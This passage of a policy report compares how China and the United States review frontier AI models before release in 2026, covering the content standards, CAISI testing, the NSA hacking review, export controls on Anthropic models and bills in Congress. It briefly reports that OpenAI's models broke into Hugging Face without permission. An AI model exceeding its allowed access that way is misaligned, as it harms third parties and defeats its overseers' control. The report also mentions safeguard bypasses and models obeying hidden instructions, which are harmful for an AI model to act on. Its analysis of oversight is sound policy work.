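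It is less clear who makes sure that the company has every approval it needs. The Measures require the company to get its other permits but do not require the Cyberspace Administration to check for them, whereas the FAA must do so for satellites. Private app stores do part of the checking, but only for companion services, where they must verify that the provider has completed its assessment and filings before they list the app.

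No health regulator helped issue either set of rules. The seven bodies that issued the 2023 Measures include the ministries of education and public security, and the five that issued the companion rules include the planning agency and the market regulator. The lack of a health regulator is surprising for the companion rules, which cover emotional dependency and suicide. Health officials can still use their own powers, but the provincial internet office receives the safety report.

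### Hacking and pathogens

None of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard refers specifically to hacking, biological weapons or a model acting on its own. An answer explaining how to make a pathogen could count as a danger to national security or to other people's health, but a content test checks only whether the model's answers are acceptable. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may still contain the knowledge, and anyone who bypasses the refusals can get it. An AI agent can also break into a power company's computer systems without producing any forbidden text.

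The standard does require companies to look for backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model, and to monitor for malicious inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers but do not assess how much its abilities could help an attacker. The July 2026 rules added emotional harms to the review but not these abilities. Chinese authorities may test for them under other standards or in private, but the risk list behind the published assessment does not name them.

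Another review may soon apply when a model leaves China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites Chinese state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered the open release and overseas licensing of their models. The controls could extend review to models that a developer publishes for download without running a chatbot. But export controls are meant to keep valuable technology in the country, so a ministry could approve the export of a model that helps with pathogens because its technology is ordinary.

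### Filing or licence

Officially, companies complete a filing, which the Cyberspace Administration presents as a way to promote innovation and orderly use. The Measures give some support for calling it a filing, since Article 17 covers "formalities for the filing" and Article 23 deals separately with "administrative permits". The drafters apparently saw the two as different.

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that registration became a licence in practice. He says the government designed it as a light check after launch, but officials began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. Loesel was warning the American government against its own pre-release review, and he gives no example of a rejected service. He also writes that all public-facing generative services must undergo the assessment, a broader requirement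 than the one in Article 17.

Still, he seems to be right about large public chatbots. Their filing requires a 90% pass rate, which a simple registration would not. The Measures set no deadline for the regulator and do not give the company a right to launch if it hears nothing. If the company launches without complying, the authorities can order it to suspend the service, so it would be wise to treat the filing as a licence.

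The description fits the other procedures less well. Local offices registered 224 applications in September and October. Under the companion rules, the provider must submit its report before launch, but provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year, so the rules do not require the company to wait for approval. The maximum fine under those rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and a popular service would probably lose far more if an app store refused it.

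Control looks weaker after launch. The standard requires companies to reassess their models in-house after important updates, and Article 17 requires them to amend their filings when necessary. Yet in September and October 2026, only one of more than 1,100 services changed its filed information. Developers surely updated many more models, so most updates probably got only the company's own check.

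Many products also reach users without following the rules. 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that by July 2026 the first stage of an official campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is several times the number of services and applications that had completed either procedure. The newsletter doesn't give the number that lacked a filing, and some may have broken other rules.

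## The United States in 2026: several agencies reviewing the same frontier models

No US federal law requires developers to have frontier models reviewed before release, but three parts of the government tested or restricted such models in 2026, or prepared to. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, tests models when developers agree to it. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order for a second voluntary review, led by security agencies, of models' hacking ability. Ten days later the Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricted two models that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic withdrew them from all its customers.

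China gives most of this work to one body that can suspend a service. In the United States, the reviewers that test models have no power to stop a release. The bureau that has some power over who gets a model reportedly acted on a tip from another company.

### Voluntary testing in the Commerce Department

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In August 2024 it signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' capabilities and safety risks and suggest improvements to the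 developers.

The institute kept testing models under the Trump administration, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports. The administration had renamed it, and many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's priorities. That left Meta as the only major American developer without an agreement, according to Reuters reporting in Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*.

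According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with some or all of their safeguards removed, so that testers can find out what the models can do, including what the safeguards would block. The Chinese content tests cannot show this because they assess only the models' answers. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

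By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include assessments done after release, so it doesn't show how often CAISI finished early enough to influence a developer's decision.

It does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press article in La Nación. It has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, held the job for four days in April before officials reportedly pushed him out. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

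### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Section 3 of the final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three agencies 60 days to design a review. The agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The review has four steps.

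1. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The Director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
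4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which might include operators of power grids or banks that need to strengthen their defences.

CAISI has little formal role in the review, although the Commerce Department had already named it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. The order required the three lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, when they designed the review. The NSA Director does not have to consult the Secretary or NIST about a particular model. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has no guaranteed say in which models the government treats as dangerously capable of hacking. The NSA can still ask for its opinion.

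It is also unclear which of the three agencies is in charge. The order names the Treasury first, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, divides section 3 into a classified test led by the NSA and a framework for disclosing models led by the Treasury. Only the decision to designate a model clearly belongs to one person. The briefing adds that the order leaves the agencies' technical roles vague and provides no new money.

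The government can have a model for much longer than 30 days before its public release without breaking the 30-day limit. The limit applies only to the period before release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. It also applies only to models already designated as covered. The NSA can hardly make that designation without testing the model, and the order sets no deadline for it. If a developer submits a model on 1 July, the NSA designates it on 1 September, and trusted partners receive it on 1 October, the government will have had the model for three months within the limit.

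If the government has not finished by the end of that time, the developer can go ahead, since it doesn't need permission. The order has no rule about later changes to a model. A developer that retrains a released model and makes it much better at hacking could treat the change as a minor update and not report it. CAISI's agreements at least provide for testing after release.

The NSA also has an interest in using the models. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with companies so that agency staff could widely use the most advanced models. An agency that wants to use a model has good reason to test it thoroughly, but it may be less keen to publicise what the model can do or to discourage a developer from finishing it.

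### A threshold that concerns hacking alone

Only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a covered frontier model. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. This may matter little for general-purpose models, since the best ones tend to be good at both. It matters more for a model trained specifically for biology, because there is no reason to expect one to be good at hacking.

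The order does not restrict what the government may look for once it has access to a covered model, so the NSA could invite biologists to take part. But the lead agencies specialise in finance, intelligence and computer security. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, describes the finished framework as a test of models' ability to hack.

That leaves CAISI as the most likely reviewer of biological and chemical risks. It worked with the British institute on the 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1, which included biology, and its newer agreements cover national security risks in general. But it has no duty to test for biological or chemical risks before a release, and developers can decline to take part, so these risks are a gap under this report's definition. Hacking is also a gap, even with two sets of reviewers, because the NSA has to decide only about models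 that developers bring to it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the order may fail to catch dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short.

It is harder to say who should examine loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without permission. The NSA's test could identify the skill needed to do this, but it would not necessarily reveal whether a model with that skill stays within its instructions.

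Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents behave, even when they book a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight in the end, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way. An agency required to examine this risk would therefore lack a reliable method for doing so.

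American policy was once somewhat broader. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the new order with Biden's 2023 order, which Trump cancelled on his first day back in office, and describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Pathogen risks do not fit neatly under either heading, which is one reason to name risks individually when dividing a review.

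### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular company now needs a licence. The letter covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees.

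Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The letter therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Toronto. Anthropic decided it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports. Its older models remained available.

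The letter came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the bureau relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), and on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

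Accounts of the reason for the letter differ. The risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says that Amazon had reportedly given the administration a report about a way to bypass the safeguards on Mythos 5, and that the White House was worried about China's access to the model. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way to bypass some of Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's view. Neither RANE nor Anthropic attributed the letter to a test by CAISI or the NSA.

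The department lifted the controls in two steps. It first let Anthropic release the models to specific trusted partners. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Export control is a clumsy way to deal with a weak safeguard, because it depends on who receives a technology. Under the letter, an American criminal could legally have kept access to Fable 5 while Anthropic's foreign safety researchers lost theirs. In practice Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company with better identity checks might have kept selling the model to Americans without fixing the weakness.

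The suspension also affected customers outside the dispute. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that universities, health systems and banks learned without warning that the government could cut off a supplier. If the hospital assistant had run on Fable 5, the hospital would have lost it for about two and a half weeks, though nobody had questioned the assistant's doses. The assistant's maker could have switched to an older model, but a change that might affect the doses could have required a new submission to the FDA.

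### Why the voluntary review did not protect Anthropic

According to section 3(c) of the order of 2 June, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On 12 June Anthropic needed a licence, which the order seems to rule out.

The two are legally compatible because section 3(c) only prevents agencies from using *that section* as a source of licensing power. Section 5 explicitly preserves any authority that the law has already given to a department, such as the powers Congress gave the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2018. Anthropic also could not have enforced the order in court, because under section 5 the order creates no rights against the government.

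The three agencies had until 1 August to design their review, but finishing it sooner would not have given Anthropic any more protection. A developer could submit its model to CAISI and then to the NSA, fix every problem they found, and still receive a letter from the export bureau the next day.

The bureau did not have to consult the other reviewers first, which is the lowest level in Freeman and Rossi's ranking of consultation duties. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The bureau and CAISI even belong to the same department. According to NIST, the secretary who signed the letter had directed CAISI's appointment as the industry's main contact for testing.

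| Body | What it is concerned with | Can the developer decline? | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The model's capabilities and risks for national security | Yes | None |
| NSA, with the Treasury and CISA | The model's hacking ability | Yes | None under the order |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Foreign access to the model | No | Can require a licence |

The last row probably changes how developers see the first two. A company may volunteer for a test partly because it fears what the government could do if it refused. De Mooy thinks the system worked this way in its first two months, with officials applying pressure and companies judging that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, goes further and calls the system de facto licensing. That may be too strong for CAISI's tests, which long predate the letter, but it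 fairly describes how the summer must have looked to a developer with a new model to release.

Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to create that process, and several bills would require some form of review.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

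OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages that summer, while the agencies were still designing the review. For two weeks, only approved organisations could use it. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations had such access by early August, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

In a staged release, a bank that gets a model skilled at hacking two weeks before criminals do can use it to find and fix its own weaknesses. But the bank also gains an advantage over competitors not on the early-access list, and a university laboratory that might have found a flaw in the model has to wait. De Mooy also complains that the GPT-5.6 case left basic rules undefined, including when the review period starts, what justifies extending it and what happens when it runs out.

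The White House's voluntary framework for AI testing was supposed to settle such matters. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that companies would meet officials the next day to discuss it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October.

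As a result, outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers or who has been allowed to read it. Conner adds that it is also unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would help explain press reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American review was over. If the framework does restrict sharing, it may make reviews less reliable. The British institute tests with its own staff and methods, so its errors are probably at least partly independent of the NSA's. Delaying its tests until after release would remove the kind of second check that Landau valued when it would be most useful.

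### The case for secrecy, and the reply

There are good reasons to keep part of this review secret. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign governments would learn which methods of attack most worry the Americans. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system would also help criminals if it came out before those systems were fixed.

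Secrecy also protects developers, who are handing over their most valuable property before release. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models on federal systems could make those systems a target. Each additional reviewer adds another place from which someone might steal information about an unreleased model, a risk that hardly arises with duplicate reviews of maize or stents.

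De Mooy accepts that the government should review frontier models before release and keep some technical details classified, but argues that it can still publish the rules. Export law already works this way for encryption and computer chips. The government publishes technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, and keeps its assessment methods secret. For AI, the public threshold might be the amount of computing used in training. Biden's order used 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure.

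De Mooy admits that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power, and cheap additional training can make a model much stronger without taking it over a computing threshold. She would therefore use a published threshold only to tell developers to expect a review, and use tests to judge danger. That seems a sensible compromise, since publishing the threshold would reveal nothing about the NSA's hacking tests.

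She also wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and she wants yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed and how long the reviews took. None of this would help an attacker, and Congress could use the statistics to see how many models the NSA reviews each year.

Her proposal for deadlines is more debatable. If the deadline passed, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked another legal power and stated its basis for doing so. This would stop officials from delaying a company indefinitely. But the most unusual models take the longest to understand, so they would be the most likely to be released because time ran out. The same would be true of novel space missions under the Commerce Department's proposed certificate. The risk is acceptable only if officials have a suitable power to fall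 back on, and in June they used export control.

Another criticism is that nobody checks the NSA's work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA Director has authority over both the standard and the decision about which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies, because they depend on money from the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs.

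### CAISI stops publishing

In June, within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

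The loss affects other regulators as well as the public. If CAISI found that a model obeyed instructions hidden in documents, even a short published report would warn the FDA, the maker of the hospital assistant and every bank using the same model. Without such a report, they depend on the developer to tell them about the problem. British sector regulators are in much the same position, but the British institute still publishes some of its findings.

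CAISI may also be becoming less independent of the White House. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office.

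Some observers think this could bring the testers more influence and perhaps a larger budget. The NSA Director must consult the science adviser and the National Cyber Director, among others, about covered models, so CAISI's findings might still inform the decision. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down inconvenient results to please the industry. Without published reports, outsiders would find this hard to notice.

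### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety. NDTV Profit names the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Meta had not joined CAISI's testing agreements in the spring. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

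The accord adds private auditors as reviewers but doesn't specify how their work fits with the government's. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if developers are also building their own evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. Auditors might check whether a company follows its own procedures while CAISI and the NSA check what the model can do, or they might duplicate the government's tests. They would be weaker reviewers than a public body in one respect, because the company can limit what they see and stop using them.

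An order signed the same day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made "super intelligence" the administration's term for AI. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official among the vice chairs. The Force has 120 days to report to the President, so its report is due in early 2027.

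The Force's remit is much wider than the order's. It will consider biological threats, the water supply, energy, transport, farming and finance. It will also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such reporting would help every reviewer, since the government cannot investigate incidents it has not heard about. But the Force will study these risks in general, and nothing reported about its charter suggests that it will test particular models before release.

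In an October interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, one vice chair, Scott Kupor, suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials kept the ability to verify the results and take enforcement action. That would give the accord's auditors the backing of a public body, but he did not say which agency.

The Force may not go that far. Officials have said that it will leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk and recommend improvements under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force's work could continue past the deadline or move to a permanent agency. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that the plan lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Existing powers may be too narrow. The power the government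 used in June concerned foreigners' access to a model, so it would be an odd basis for holding back a model because it could help an American make a pathogen.

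## Bills in Congress: one reviewer, several reviewers, or exemptions

Congress could pass a law deciding who reviews a frontier model before release. By the start of December 2026 it had not done so, but it had several proposals.

- The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would have the Energy Department test models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* names its authors as Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.
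- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would give CAISI a basis in law and have it license private reviewers.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a bill that the same two members introduced in July. It keeps the private reviewers and adds a power to stop a model in an emergency.
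- A group of senators has been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*.
- OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

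| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | If the reviewer is late | Exemption for products under a sector regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part | No deadline | None in its operative sections |
| Great American AI Act draft | Private firms licensed by CAISI | Nobody, according to the sponsors' summary | Release does not wait | None in the sponsors' summary |
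| FRONTIER Act | Private firms licensed by the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Release does not wait, and an emergency order can lapse | None |
| Senate draft | In dispute | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Nobody | The developer may release | None in its evaluation clause |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

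The FRONTIER Act covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. It places more duties on larger developers, and the largest must meet all of them.

| Developer | Size over the previous 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model no later than its release, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
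| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan. The verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the test the EPA applied to StarLink's insecticide, except that a private firm would make the judgment.

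Neither of them can hold back a model. The verifier's reports also don't have to coincide with releases, so if a developer releases a model a week after one report, the next may not come for almost six months. Two safeguards address this gap. A verifier that decides its earlier conclusions no longer hold must send a new report within seven days, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, can order an extra assessment at any time.

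If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can then use the bill's emergency power.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order can restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days.
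2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

These deadlines favour the developer. If it requests a hearing on day 10, the decision is due on day 40 and the provisional order expires on day 45 at the latest. A Secretary who hasn't decided by then cannot issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order in force. The Secretary also cannot issue a new provisional order unless the facts have materially changed. The department would have about six weeks to understand a model that might be unlike any built before. That protects companies from an indefinite ban on weak evidence, but the bill would be safer if it allowed one short extension.

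An emergency order could also apply to the hospital assistant, since it normally covers modified versions of the model. The Secretary may limit an order to particular users or purposes, and so could let hospitals keep their access. But the bill requires the Secretary to consult only the Under Secretary, not the FDA, which would know how losing the software would affect a ward.

### The clause that keeps other agencies out

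The FRONTIER Act does not exempt products that a sector regulator oversees, so it treats a model inside a medical device like any other. Its definition of catastrophic risk separates its scope from that of sector regulators. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An overdose that kills one patient falls far short of this definition, so it remains a matter for the FDA. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

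The bill's savings clause covers only the states, which could still "regulate the use or deployment of AI systems by deployers or users", for example through privacy law. Federal regulators mostly don't need such a clause, because they keep their powers if a bill leaves their statutes unchanged.

The exception is in section 8, which makes the emergency order "the exclusive means by which any department, agency, officer, or employee" of the United States may restrict a developer's frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit also applies to the President, and a developer could go to court to stop any other federal action on that ground. Section 8 keeps other agencies out of the Commerce Secretary's subject, unlike the FAA's clause on satellites, which keeps the FAA itself out of subjects that other agencies regulate.

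The clause would give developers some of the certainty they lacked in June, when the export-control bureau restricted Anthropic's models. Officials could no longer use export law as a substitute for a safety order. But whether the clause applies depends on the reason for an action. If the bureau's reason was China's access to the model rather than an imminent catastrophe, it could still send the same letter. A court would then have to decide which reason had led the bureau to act.

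A greater danger is that the clause turns an overlap into a gap. Suppose officials at the Department of Homeland Security conclude that a model is about to help attackers shut down a regional power grid, and the Commerce Secretary disagrees. No other official could restrict the model on that ground, even one who understood power grids better. A single clear decision may be worth that risk, but then the bill should at least require the Secretary to hear from the agencies it bars from acting.

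### An office with many duties and no budget

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' plans, rules for licensing verifiers, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model is substantial. The office would also have to review incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post, argues that the bill creates the Under Secretary's position in little more than a definition. The bill's text supports this. It authorises no money for the office, and the fees developers pay are meant to cover only the cost of registration.

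The main assessment duty depends on the office, because very large developers need a verifier only from one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients. Delays in licensing would therefore postpone the duty, which would never take effect if the office licensed no one.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law would take effect without delay, but large developers would have a year to publish their first plan under the federal law. States could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. Khan warns of the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint, which also overrides state laws. If Congress ends the state rules before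 the federal ones work, developers will be subject to neither. Delaying the override until the first verifiers are at work would avoid most of this problem.

### The earlier draft and a rival centre

The Great American AI Act draft included more funding for its reviewer, CAISI. According to Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, and could pay technical experts above the usual government scale. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a CAISI-licensed verifier. The summary lists no power to block or suspend a model.

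The draft Great American AI Act runs to 269 pages, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). For three years, the bill would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not general laws or laws on how people use AI.

The draft did more than the later bill to connect the safety reviewer with other regulators. CAISI would produce resources to help other agencies evaluate AI. It would also meet with those agencies and with companies twice a year, partly to speed up national standards for AI in fields such as biotechnology, agriculture and health care. In the case of the hospital assistant, the FDA might learn how CAISI tests for hidden instructions in documents. But two meetings a year are no substitute for a duty to warn the FDA when a particular model fails such a test.

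According to the summary, the Commerce Secretary would also have to stop a new programme of AI testing facilities from repeating work that the Energy Department or private companies already do. Few of these proposals include an explicit duty to prevent duplication.

The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, so the two bodies could both end up in the Commerce Department. A third bill, H.R. 9363, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST. The House Science Committee's text would add it as section 5304 of a 2020 law on AI, the same section number that the Great American draft uses for CAISI. The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 to 0 in June, Mondaq reports. Members of both parties seem to agree that the government needs a testing centre, but not on where in the government to put it.

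### The Energy Department and the Senate draft

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, the same as in the House bills. A developer would have to hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

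The department would test the system and give the developer a formal report on the risks, but it would not approve or reject the system as a licensing body would. A developer that had taken part could release its system even if the report was alarming.

The bill sets no deadline for testing and does not make clear what "participate" requires while testing is under way. If joining the programme and handing over files is enough, a developer can release its model the next day. If the developer must wait for the report, the department could delay the release indefinitely. Congress should settle which meaning applies before passing the bill.

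The bill could also apply to the company that makes the hospital assistant, because it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use. A company that retrained a frontier model to suggest doses might need to join the Energy Department's programme as well as apply to the FDA. The operative sections don't exempt such a company or require the two agencies to coordinate. The agencies would at least look for different things, since the programme concentrates on dangers such as weapons, self-replication and loss of human control.

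The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. The bill is perhaps best understood as a way to collect evidence before Congress decides how to regulate.

A draft from Senate talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would go further. Two Senate aides told Reuters that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models that it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. In September, negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

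The main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar said that any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Because no text had been published, it was impossible to tell whether the draft exempted any products or what would happen if a reviewer was late. Cruz has said the draft covers catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that it would divide review by kind of risk, as the House bills do.

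### OpenAI's proposal: a compulsory test with no veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked people or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

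Khan argues that this makes the test more like advice than a barrier to release, because publishing a warning doesn't stop the release and suing the developer after a catastrophe doesn't undo the harm. The deadline for automatic release also ends the delay when CAISI has the most work. She recommends matching CAISI's funding to its workload or, failing that, replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

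An extension would help when many models arrive at once, but not when CAISI receives more models each year than it can evaluate. Suppose CAISI can evaluate one model a month and has 60 days for each. If four developers submit models in the same week, CAISI would finish two on time and the other two would be released untested. A 60-day extension would let it finish all four. But if developers submit 20 models every year, CAISI can evaluate only 12, and extensions would just lengthen the queue. Only more staff or fewer models would solve that problem. OpenAI's plan would reduce the number of evaluations by covering only the most capable models and re-evaluating new versions only when they cross a threshold.

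A serious argument for OpenAI's deadline is that an agency able to delay a release by doing nothing has a veto, even if the law denies it one. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public is a legitimate aim, but thinks the drawbacks are too great for the worst risks.

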